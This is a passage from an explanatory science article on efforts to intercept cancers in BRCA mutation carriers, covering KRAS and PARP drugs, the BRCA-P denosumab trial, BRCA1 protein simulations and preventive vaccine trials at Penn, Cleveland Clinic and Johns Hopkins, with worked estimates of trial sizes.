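Some tumours still grew during long-term treatment. They were as aggressive as typical KPC tumours but still responded partly to the drug. The researchers sequenced the tumours' DNA and found no consistent gains or losses of genes that would explain their resistance. Resistance is also common in patients who take a KRAS drug on its own, according to *Advances in KRAS-Targeted Therapies for Pancreatic Cancer*. Than argues that a precancer should be easier to eliminate because its cells vary less than a tumour's, so it is less likely to contain one that can survive the drug.

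### From mice to carriers

None of the mice had a BRCA mutation. The drugs might still work in carriers, whose PanINs should also depend on KRAS. But cells that have lost BRCA repair accumulate mutations quickly, and one of those could make them resistant.

The mice also all had the G12D mutation. A person's PanINs start separately and can have different KRAS mutations, so a drug like RMC-9945 might remove some and leave others. A broader drug would reach more of them, but it would also act on the normal proteins in healthy cells.

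The *GATA4* paper questions whether pancreatic cancer begins in PanINs, and the drug study does not settle this. The drugs act on any cell that depends on KRAS, so if some cancers grow from such cells without passing through a PanIN, the treatment could have delayed those cancers too. The number of PanINs would then be a poor measure of whether a drug was working.

The FDA approved daraxonrasib on August 26, 2026 for certain patients whose pancreatic cancer has spread, mostly people who have already had another treatment, according to The Cancer Letter's *Brian Wolpin celebrates FDA approval of daraxonrasib in pancreatic cancer* (2026). Frederick National Laboratory reports that in the drug's main trial, it reduced the risk of death by 60% and increased the median time before the cancer grew to 7.3 months, from 3.5.

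The drug's side effects in an early trial were mostly mild or moderate rash, diarrhoea and nausea, and under 5% of patients had severe side effects, according to *Broad-Spectrum RAS Inhibition in Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*. But a healthy 45-year-old carrier might have to take it on and off for decades, and nobody knows what effects that would have. KPC mice with tumours kept a normal weight on RMC-7977, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence about long-term harm in people.

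Penn's researchers want to start with patients whose doctors are already monitoring their pancreatic cysts. These cysts are larger than PanINs and usually harmless, but surgeons often remove them if they grow. Cysts are a practical choice because doctors could see on scans whether a drug shrinks them. A smaller cyst would not prove that the patient's PanINs had gone too. If the approach works, the team expects it to be most useful for people at high risk, including those with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations, according to Penn Medicine.

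The Basser Center helped pay for the mouse study, along with the National Institutes of Health, the US Department of Defense, the charity Conquer Cancer and Revolution Medicines. The company's scientists also took part in the study, and Than, Stanger and Vonderheide are inventors on a provisional patent application related to the work. Penn has not said whether the Basser Center's share came from the Grays' $55 million. Two other donors, Ilana Katz Sand and Michael Sand, supported Than's fellowship, according to Penn Medicine's *Support for trainees ensures a bright future for BRCA science* (2026).

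Other researchers are trying to attack mutant KRAS with vaccines. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Experimental KRAS Vaccine Generates Immune Response Against Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) describes one.

### PARP inhibitors and the working copy

PARP inhibitors exploit the DNA repair problem that BRCA mutations cause. PARP is an enzyme that helps cells mend breaks in a single strand of DNA. The drugs block the enzyme and can also trap it on the DNA. When the cell next copies its DNA, the damage can become a break through both strands. A cell with working BRCA proteins can repair that break, but in a cell without them the damage builds up until the cell dies.

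Sharon Cantor's laboratory at UMass Chan Medical School has challenged this explanation. BRCA1 also prevents single-stranded gaps from forming as a cell copies its DNA, and PARP inhibitors make these gaps worse. Cantor's group argues that the gaps, rather than the double-strand breaks, make BRCA1-deficient cancers vulnerable, according to UMass Chan Medical School's *Sharon Cantor receives NIH grant to investigate new role for BRCA1* (2024).

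In both explanations, the drug works because the cell lacks BRCA protein, so a precancer that still has its working copy of the gene can probably survive the drug. If it lost that copy a year after the patient stopped treatment, the drug would have done nothing to prevent the loss. PARP inhibitors also do most of their damage while cells are copying DNA, so they might spare p53 signatures, whose cells hardly divide.

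One working copy may not always give full protection, however. In *A new twist on the BRCA1 cancer gene*, Chen cites a 2024 study in which mice with only one working copy of Brca1 developed tumours earlier. Geneticists call this problem haploinsufficiency, and the Basser Center for BRCA's *Internal Research Grant Program* lists it as an example of the new fields "beyond DNA damage" that the institute wants to fund. If cells with one working copy do repair DNA poorly, a PARP inhibitor might harm very early precancers after all, but it might also harm a carrier's healthy cells, since nearly all of them have only one working copy too.

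The known side effects of PARP inhibitors are a concern for healthy people. The drugs often cause nausea, tiredness and low blood counts, and a small number of patients develop leukaemia or a related bone marrow disease. Many of those patients had also received chemotherapy, which can cause the same diseases, so the risk for a healthy carrier is hard to estimate.

Suppose 1,000 BRCA2 carriers took a PARP inhibitor that prevented half of all pancreatic cancers. Their lifetime risk is 5–10%, so 25 to 50 of them would avoid the disease. If the drug caused leukaemia in 1%, ten others would develop it. The other 900 or more would put up with the side effects for no benefit, although the drug might also prevent some breast or prostate cancers.

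No large trial appears to have tested a PARP inhibitor in carriers who have never had cancer. The Basser Center for BRCA has funded Stanger's efforts to make PARP inhibitors more effective against BRCA-related cancer. It also gave Gerburg Wulf of Harvard Medical School a grant for "A Short Treatment to Intercept Nascent BRCA1/2 Breast Cancers", though the title does not name the treatment.

### The BRCA-P trial of a bone drug

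Denosumab has got further than either of these approaches in healthy carriers. Doctors already use this antibody to treat osteoporosis because it blocks RANK ligand, a protein that promotes the breakdown of bone. The protein also stimulates some breast cells to multiply, and laboratory studies suggest that a BRCA1 mutation makes those cells oversensitive to it, according to Breast Cancer Trials' *The BRCA-P*. Blocking the protein might therefore stop breast cancer from starting, which is closer to prevention than interception.

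BRCA-P, an international trial in women with BRCA1 mutations, began in July 2019 and is planned to include 2,918 women, according to ctis.eu's *BRCA-P*. Researchers randomly assign each woman to denosumab or a placebo, and neither she nor her doctors know which she is getting. She has an injection every six months for up to five years, and the researchers then follow her for another five, according to the American register entry *Studying the Effect of Denosumab on Preventing Breast Cancer*. They will count invasive breast cancers and ductal carcinoma in situ, and look for any effect on ovarian and other cancers.

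The trial has to be so large because a drug's effect would be hard to distinguish from chance in a small one. A 72% risk of breast cancer by age 80 is roughly 2% a year through adult life. If half the women take the placebo, about 140 of them would develop breast cancer in five years, compared with about 93 in the other half if the drug prevented a third of cancers. In a trial of 300 women, the same drug would reduce the number from 14 to 9 or 10, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

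The trial has stopped recruiting in the United States, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Studying the Effect of Denosumab on Preventing Breast Cancer*, and in Britain, according to the ISRCTN registry's *Study to determine the preventive effect of denosumab on breast cancer* (2022). The European register still lists it as recruiting, perhaps because sites there remain open or because the entry is out of date. No results seem to be available. The American entry, last updated in 2024, gives July 2027 as the expected completion date for the main result's data.

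Denosumab could also help protect the bones of women who have had their ovaries removed, since early menopause weakens bone. But bone loss can speed up again when someone stops taking the drug, so doctors would need a plan for the end of the five years. Even if the trial succeeds, it will not show whether the drug helps BRCA2 carriers, because it does not include them.

### Testing a drug before planned surgery

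Researchers can learn something much sooner from a window-of-opportunity trial, which tests a drug while a patient waits for an operation that is already planned. A carrier planning a preventive mastectomy might give a small tissue sample and then take a drug for a few weeks. After the operation, a pathologist compares the removed tissue with the first sample. A placebo group helps show whether the drug caused any change. The patient doesn't need an extra operation, and the researchers get far more tissue than from a biopsy.

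Denosumab went through a similar test before BRCA-P. Carriers took it once a month for three months, and afterwards fewer of their breast cells were dividing. That was encouraging, but the test could not show whether the women would develop fewer cancers. Women in BRCA-P get the injections only every six months, so the effect on their breast cells may be weaker.

The method works less well for STICs because they are rare. Even if 3% of high-risk women have one at surgery, a trial of 100 women would include only about three, so finding none in the treated group could easily be luck. Researchers would need about 1,500 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that halved the rate from 3% to 1.5%. In smaller trials, they would have to look for changes in tissue that appears healthy, such as fewer dividing cells or less DNA damage, and hope that those changes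 predict fewer cancers.

Researchers can study PanINs from patients having surgery for early pancreatic cancer, because the tissue around the tumour often contains them. Brian Wolpin and Andrew Aguirre of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and their colleagues plan to examine PanINs from patients who take a KRAS drug before surgery. This would be the first direct study of how these drugs affect human precancers, according to The Mark Foundation's *Detection and Interception of KRAS-Mutant Pancreatic Cancer Using Small Molecule RAS(ON) Inhibitors*. As with STICs, cancer cells can complicate the work by spreading back along the ducts and looking like PanINs.

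The same team wants to attach a radioactive label to the drugs so that a PET scan can show where KRAS is active. If this works, doctors could measure PanINs without removing tissue, which would make it far easier to choose whom to treat and to tell whether a drug was working. The lesions are microscopic, though, so a scan might show only the total signal from many of them. Revolution Medicines is supplying the drugs.

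### Repairing the BRCA1 protein

Gregory Bowman of Penn is working on a different kind of drug that would help a faulty BRCA1 protein work. The best guide to his institute-funded project is probably a 2025 preprint by Bhattacharjee and Bowman, *Pathogenic BRCA1 mutations disrupt allosteric control by BARD1*, which fits the title of Bowman's earlier Basser grant on protein dynamics.

One end of BRCA1 helps attach a small tag, ubiquitin, to other proteins, but only when paired with a second protein, BARD1. This was puzzling because BARD1 does not touch the part of BRCA1 that holds the enzyme carrying the tag. Bhattacharjee and Bowman suspected that BARD1 changes BRCA1's shape from a distance.

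They tested this with molecular dynamics, a way of simulating how a protein moves. The computer starts with the position of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each one a tiny distance and repeats. The team simulated about a thousandth of a second in total. At a typical step length of two millionths of a billionth of a second, that would take around 500 billion steps. Volunteers supplied much of the computing power by running parts of the simulation on their own machines through the Folding@home project.

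The researchers then sorted similar shapes into groups, called states, and counted how often the protein moved from one to another:

Tᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ / Σₖ Cᵢₖ

Here Cᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, and Tᵢⱼ is the chance that a protein in state i will be in state j a moment later. From these chances they could work out what share of its time the protein spends in each state. Suppose a protein has only two states, open and collapsed. If an open protein has a 10% chance of collapsing at each step, and a collapsed one has a 1% chance of opening, the protein will be open about 9% of the time.

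On its own, BRCA1 was usually collapsed, with the part that binds BARD1 folded in on itself. BARD1 held that part open, which also moved a distant part of BRCA1, the linchpin, into the position needed for tagging. Three harmful mutations made the linchpin less likely to be in that position, even when the rest of the protein was open. A pair of mutations known to make BRCA1 more active made it more likely.

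The simulations relied on physics, and machine learning helped the team analyse them. The team trained a neural network called DiffNet on protein shapes from the simulations, labelled by whether BARD1 was present. The network scored each shape from 0 (inactive) to 1 (active), and the researchers looked for distances within the protein that rose or fell with the score. They found two that changed together, one at the part that grips BARD1 and one near the tagging site. A person could have measured either distance, but might not have known which of the many possible distances to examine.

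Bhattacharjee and Bowman suggest two ways to turn this into a drug. A small molecule could hold BRCA1 in a shape that keeps the linchpin in place, or it could glue BRCA1 to the enzyme that carries the tag. Earlier laboratory work gives the idea some support, since adding the two activating mutations to a BRCA1 protein with C61G, one of the three harmful mutations, restored normal tagging. A drug would have to do the same without changing the gene. Folding@home's *BRCA1 in breast cancer* reports that research on such treatments has begun.

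AI could be more useful at that stage. Bowman's group has also developed PocketMiner, a neural network that predicts where a moving protein will briefly open a pocket that a drug could fit into. Penn Medicine says it did this roughly a million times faster than other methods. The BRCA1 preprint does not use PocketMiner.

A drug of this kind would help only some carriers. The three harmful mutations each change a single building block of the protein, and mutations of this type make up 36% of those found in BRCA1. Many others cut the protein short, which may leave too little to repair. Researchers still debate how much BRCA1's tagging activity matters for preventing cancer. The drug would restore the protein only while the drug was in the body, so a carrier might have to take it for decades.

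## Vaccines against precancers

A few doses of a vaccine might protect a carrier for years, so she would not have to keep taking a drug. Penn has given an experimental vaccine to carriers who have never had cancer, and the institute is paying for work on newer vaccines. In early trials, vaccines like these have produced strong immune responses, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent cancer in carriers.

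### How a vaccine could work

Cells break down some of their proteins and display the fragments on their surface, held by molecules called HLA. T cells inspect these fragments. A CD8 T cell can kill a cell that displays a fragment it recognises, and CD4 T cells support the attack.

A cancer vaccine supplies an antigen, a protein that abnormal cells are likely to have, or the genetic instructions for making it. Dendritic cells show fragments of this protein to T cells. The T cells that recognise a fragment multiply, and some remain as memory cells. If an abnormal cell later displays the same fragment, these T cells may kill it. Most cancer vaccines also include an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

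The antigen should be common on precancers and rare on healthy tissue, and few proteins are both. A precancer grows from the body's own cells, and the body removes most T cells that react strongly to its own proteins. Susan Domchek explained in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers develop vaccine for individuals with cancer-associated gene mutations* that a virus is an easier target because its proteins look foreign. The HLA molecules that display protein fragments on cells also differ from person to person, so a fragment that appears on one carrier's cells may never appear on another's.

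Mutated proteins look more foreign to the immune system than normal ones, but its response to them is hard to predict. AACR's *From Treatment to Prevention* describes a pancreatic cancer vaccine personalised by sequencing each patient's tumour. It contained up to 20 mutated targets per patient, but only eight of 16 patients responded, each to only a few of the targets. A carrier with an invisible precancer has no tumour to sequence, so her doctors would probably need a ready-made vaccine against a target that many people share.

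### Penn's DNA vaccine

Penn's trial, NCT04367675, tests INO-5401, a vaccine from the Pennsylvania company Inovio that contains DNA for three proteins. The main target is hTERT, the working part of telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing. The other two are PSMA, which is common in prostate cancer, and WT1, which occurs in several cancers. Some participants also receive an adjuvant, INO-9012, which contains DNA for the immune signal IL-12.

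A nurse injects the DNA into a muscle and then applies short electric pulses, which open temporary pores in the cells that let more DNA in. Volunteers compared the pulses to a hard punch in the arm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn’s BRCA cancer vaccine trial aims to prevent the disease*. Each volunteer gets four doses, four weeks apart, and the researchers then check on them every 16 weeks for up to two years.

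The trial began in April 2021, 17 months before Penn announced the Grays' gift. The first 16 participants were carriers in remission. Penn started vaccinating carriers who had never had cancer in 2023, and at least 100 people were on the waiting list by early 2024. *Volunteering for cancer research* (Raeke, 2025) reported that enrolment was complete at 44 people. If the first group stayed at 16, the other 28 were healthy carriers.

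The trial mainly tests whether the vaccine is safe and tolerable, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Vaccine Therapy (INO-5401 with or without INO-9012) Followed by Electroporation*. The researchers will also measure immune responses in blood and, when participants have preventive surgery, in tissue from the breast, ovary or fallopian tube. The tissue could show whether T cells reach the places where cancer starts.

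The trial cannot show whether the vaccine prevents cancer, because it has no unvaccinated group and some participants have already had the organs at greatest risk removed. Women could join only if they were past menopause or had undergone certain operations, such as removal of the fallopian tubes. The trial therefore excludes many of the younger women who would gain most from an alternative to surgery.

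Domchek, Torres and colleagues submitted an abstract on the trial, *Phase Ib study of a plasmid DNA–based immunotherapy*, to the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Two of the authors work for Inovio and own stock in it. Full safety and immune results do not seem to be out yet. The register entry, *INO 5401 Vaccination in BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers*, lists November 30, 2026 as the date for finishing the main measurements and February 2027 as the end of the trial, about a year later than Penn had planned.

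### What earlier telomerase vaccines achieved

Robert Vonderheide led an earlier trial of the hTERT DNA vaccine in 93 patients with early-stage cancers that were likely to return. Domchek says the vaccine was safe in that trial and could produce an immune response, which persuaded the team to ask the Food and Drug Administration to allow a trial in BRCA carriers.

*Clinical immunotherapy in pancreatic cancer* gives results for 34 pancreatic cancer patients who had no sign of disease after treatment and then received a vaccine. They tolerated it well, and 41.4% were still free of disease after 18 months. Patients who produced T cells against hTERT tended to do better. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how many would have stayed free of disease without the vaccine.

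In a placebo-controlled lung cancer trial of another telomerase vaccine, Vx-001, the 89 vaccinated patients lived no longer than the 101 who had the placebo, according to *Telomeres, telomerase, and cancer*. Only 29% of the vaccinated patients had a lasting immune response, but they lived for a median of 21.3 months, compared with 13.4 months for the others. The vaccine may help when it produces a response. But healthier patients may both respond better and live longer, and patients who die early have no chance to show a lasting response.

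Telomerase is active in about 95% of human cancers, but that figure does not show how common it is in precancers. The cells in a p53 signature hardly divide, so they may not need much of it. *Telomerase as a therapeutic Bullseye* reports high levels in healthy blood-forming cells, B cells and T cells, so a strong immune response against telomerase could in principle harm the immune system. The review also says that researchers have reported no severe side effects from immunotherapy aimed at hTERT.

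"Shared epitopes create safety and efficacy concerns in several cancer vaccines", an analysis quoted on Larvol's *INO-5401* page, lists INO-5401 among five vaccines with a "suboptimal design". The criticism is based on fragments of the target proteins that also occur in other human proteins. T cells that recognise those fragments might attack healthy tissue, or the body may already have removed those T cells. The analysis is a reason to watch the safety results closely, but not evidence that the vaccine has harmed anyone.

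### The institute's vaccine pipeline

The institute's own vaccine programme, the $5 million Immune-Interception Initiative, uses mRNA instead of DNA. DNA has to reach a cell's nucleus to work, but mRNA does not, and a tiny fat particle called a lipid nanoparticle can carry it into the cell without electric pulses. mRNA is also quick to make. Drew Weissman told Penn Medicine that his laboratory can produce it in a couple of weeks.

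Three laboratories work on different parts of the vaccine at the same time. Weissman's laboratory looks for antigens, Christopher Hunter's looks for adjuvants, and Mohamad-Gabriel Alameh's develops the nanoparticles. When they have a promising combination, Vonderheide's laboratory will test it before any human trial, and Anthony Phan of Hunter's laboratory will measure how strongly it activates the immune system. Alameh's team can then make the vaccine to the standard that human trials require.

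"We don't know what the right choices are," Weissman said of the antigens to target. His team wants to find the antigens most widely shared among people with, for example, a BRCA2 mutation. The Basser Center for BRCA describes the goal as "personalized" interception, which may mean matching a vaccine to the mutation a person inherited rather than to an individual tumour.

Neither Penn Medicine nor the Basser Center mentions AI in describing how the team will choose antigens. Weissman's laboratory may well use it, since vaccine researchers often use neural networks to predict which protein fragments HLA molecules will display. Scientists also have to establish that precancers make the protein and healthy tissue does not, which requires samples like the STICs in the precancer atlas.

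Hunter's leading adjuvant is IL-12, the same signal that Penn is testing in its DNA trial. In *An Il12 mRNA-LNP adjuvant enhances mRNA vaccine-induced CD8 T cell responses* (2025), Aunins, Phan and colleagues added mRNA for IL-12 to mRNA vaccines in mice. The mice produced more CD8 T cells, including more memory cells, and were better protected against melanoma and listeria, a bacterial infection. The institute helped pay for the study, according to Penn Today, so the Grays' gift has contributed to at least one published vaccine study.

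The experiment was an easier test than intercepting a precancer would be. The melanoma cells and the bacteria both carried OVA, a protein from egg white, according to the abstract of *An IL-12 mRNA-LNP adjuvant durably enhances the CD8+ T cell response* (Aunins et al.). OVA is foreign to a mouse, whereas most proteins in a human precancer are not foreign to the patient. In the melanoma part of the study, the researchers gave the vaccine as a treatment, so they did not test whether it could stop a tumour from forming.

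IL-12 can be dangerous if it spreads through the body. In early trials, the protein itself caused severe and sometimes fatal reactions, according to *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines*. Patients have tolerated DNA encoding IL-12 well, probably because their cells then make small amounts of the protein near the injection. Another way to limit its spread is to anchor it to the surface of the cells that display the antigen, as Peng (2025) describes in *Membrane-IL12 adjuvant mRNA vaccine polarizes pre-effector T cells for optimized tumor control*.

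### Trials at Cleveland Clinic and Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Johns Hopkins University have tested vaccines with different kinds of target.

| | Penn | Cleveland Clinic | Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | hTERT, PSMA and WT1 | Alpha-lactalbumin | Six KRAS mutations |
| Participants | 44 | 35 | 20 |
| At inherited risk, without cancer | About 28 | 4 | 20 |
| Doses | Four, four weeks apart | Three, two weeks apart | Four over 13 weeks |
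| Share with an immune response | Not yet published | 74% | 90% |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because the Johns Hopkins team counted people whose T-cell response rose at least 2.5-fold, while the Cleveland team measured both T cells and antibodies.

Alpha-lactalbumin is a milk protein that breasts make during breastfeeding and then stop making. About 70% of triple-negative breast cancers, which are aggressive and lack the three usual drug targets, also make it. The late Vincent Tuohy, who developed the vaccine against alpha-lactalbumin, called this kind of target a "retired protein". A woman who planned to breastfeed would presumably have to wait until afterward to be vaccinated, because the vaccine could lead her immune system to attack the breast while it is making milk.

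Most of the trial's participants were women who had already had cancer. Cleveland Clinic (2025) reports that 26 participants had finished treatment for early triple-negative cancer and five still had some cancer after treatment. Only four were healthy people with high-risk mutations, and all four had chosen preventive mastectomy. The researchers are examining their breast tissue for inflammation, which will help show whether the vaccine harms healthy breasts.

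Cleveland Clinic's *Breast Cancer Vaccine Moves One Step Forward* (2026) reports that the highest tolerable dose was 10 micrograms and that everyone who received it had a mild reaction at the injection site. Reactions at the injection site were the only side effects that limited the dose, according to Healio's *Trial of vaccine for triple-negative breast cancer yields encouraging results* (2025). The researchers set a strict limit on side effects because they hope to give the vaccine to healthy people.

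Even if the vaccine worked perfectly, many carriers would still be at risk. Triple-negative cancers make up 70–80% of breast tumours in women with BRCA1 mutations. If 70% of these cancers contain alpha-lactalbumin, the vaccine could target about half of all breast cancers in this group, and probably a smaller share in women with BRCA2 mutations. Anixa Biosciences, which holds the licence, planned to begin a second trial in late 2026 to test whether the vaccine works.

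The Johns Hopkins vaccine targets the same gene as the KRAS drugs. It contains short pieces of the KRAS protein with the six most common KRAS mutations in pancreatic cancer. All 20 participants had an inherited risk and an abnormality on a scan, usually a small cyst. According to CancerNetwork's *First-in-Human mKRAS Vaccine Elicits Durable T-Cell Responses in High-Risk PDAC* (2026), 15% had a BRCA2 mutation and 10% had a BRCA1 mutation, or about five carriers in total.

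Their T-cell response to mutant KRAS rose by a median factor of 18.2 (range 1.8 to 167.1). An 18-fold rise can still mean few cells. If two in every million cells responded before vaccination, only 36 would respond afterward. The response to the common G12D mutation was among the weakest, with a median 8.3-fold rise. Half the participants responded to all six mutations.

Some of the T cells were still detectable after two years, but the response weakened over time. Neeha Zaidi, one of the trial's leaders, told Clinical Research News that people may need boosters. Side effects were mild or moderate, most often reactions at the injection site (85%) and fatigue (70%).

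Nobody in the trial developed pancreatic cancer during a median follow-up of 16.5 months, which is to be expected in such a small group. Even at a risk of 1% a year, 20 unvaccinated people followed for that long would have about a 76% chance of having no cases.

Of the 16 vaccinated people with follow-up scans, three had a cyst disappear and three had one shrink by at least 2 mm, a total of 37.5%, compared with 6.8% in a similar unvaccinated group. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that five people's cysts disappeared and three people's shrank, but only the lower numbers match the published percentage. The researchers chose the comparison with the unvaccinated group after the trial and did not assign people to the groups at random, so they cannot be sure that the vaccine shrank the cysts.

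The team also measured T cells only in the blood. AACR's *A Vaccine to Prevent Pancreatic Cancer in High-risk Individuals Was Safe* describes a further trial, in people about to have high-risk cysts removed, that will show whether the T cells get into the precancer. Several of the researchers have founded Adventris Pharmaceuticals, which has licensed technology from the study.

### When an immune response is not enough

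The Johns Hopkins team had earlier given the vaccine and two immunotherapy drugs to 12 patients after surgery for pancreatic cancer. *Mutant KRAS vaccine with dual checkpoint blockade in resected pancreatic cancer* reports that 11 of them had a stronger T-cell response afterwards. Yet only four were still disease-free after a median of about three years, according to AACR.

Results in October 2026 from a larger trial of a different KRAS vaccine, made by Elicio Therapeutics, gave similar reason for caution. Researchers randomly assigned 144 patients to the vaccine or standard monitoring after surgery for pancreatic cancer. The vaccine produced T cells in 99% of those who received it but did not significantly delay the cancer's return, according to an updated version of Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Vaccine Targeting KRAS in Pancreatic Cancer Shows Promise* (2024).

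Eileen O'Reilly, who helped lead the trial, thinks chance was probably to blame, because more high-risk patients ended up in the vaccine group. After six months, the cancer had not returned in 75.7% of vaccinated patients, compared with 61.7% of the others. The company is going ahead with a larger trial.

Precancers may be easier to attack than residual cancer. Kader and colleagues found active immune cells around STICs in women without cancer, and weaker immune responses once cancer was present. In mice, a KRAS vaccine stopped early precancers from progressing. These findings are good reasons to test vaccines earlier in the disease.

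### How many carriers a trial would need

To show that a vaccine prevents cancer, researchers would have to assign carriers at random to the vaccine or a placebo and wait for enough cancers to appear. A standard formula gives the number of cancers needed:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

Here d is the total number of cancers in both groups, and h is the yearly risk in vaccinated people divided by the yearly risk in unvaccinated people. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when the vaccine does nothing. For a vaccine that halves the risk, h is 0.5 and d is 66.

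Breast cancer is the most practical outcome to measure because it is the most common cancer in female carriers. The Daily Pennsylvanian cites an estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that about half of women with a BRCA mutation develop it before 70. If the risk is constant from age 30, that is about 1.7% a year. The table also assumes that half the women get the placebo, that the vaccine works immediately and does not fade, and that nobody leaves the trial or has a mastectomy.

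| Reduction in yearly risk | Cancers needed | Women needed, five years | Women needed, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 66 | 1,050 | 550 |
| A third | 191 | 2,750 | 1,400 |
| A fifth | 630 | 8,400 | 4,400 |

The five-year figure in the middle row is close to the 2,918 women planned for BRCA-P, the denosumab trial. By contrast, Penn's 28 healthy carriers would have about one breast cancer in total over two years without a vaccine, if they were all women who still had their breasts.

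A real trial would probably have to be larger. If a third of the women left or had a mastectomy, on average halfway through, the researchers would need about 20% more participants. A delayed effect could raise the number more, since a vaccine might clear precancers but do nothing for tumours already growing undetected. If it halved the risk only from the third year, a five-year trial would need about 3,500 women instead of 1,050.

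Pancreatic cancer would be harder to study because it is less common. If BRCA2 carriers have a 5–10% risk spread over 30 years, researchers would have to follow about 2,500 to 5,200 of them for ten years to detect the effect of a vaccine that halved that risk. Zaidi thinks counting cancer cases is too slow for interception trials, so the Johns Hopkins team is looking for earlier signs in blood and tissue. Researchers would still eventually need a large trial to show that those signs predict fewer cancers.

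In early 2024, The Philadelphia Inquirer put Penn's DNA vaccine seven to ten years from wide use, which would mean 2031 to 2034. If Penn began a large trial in 2028, took two years to enrol participants and followed them for five, the results would arrive in 2035, and regulators would still have to review them.
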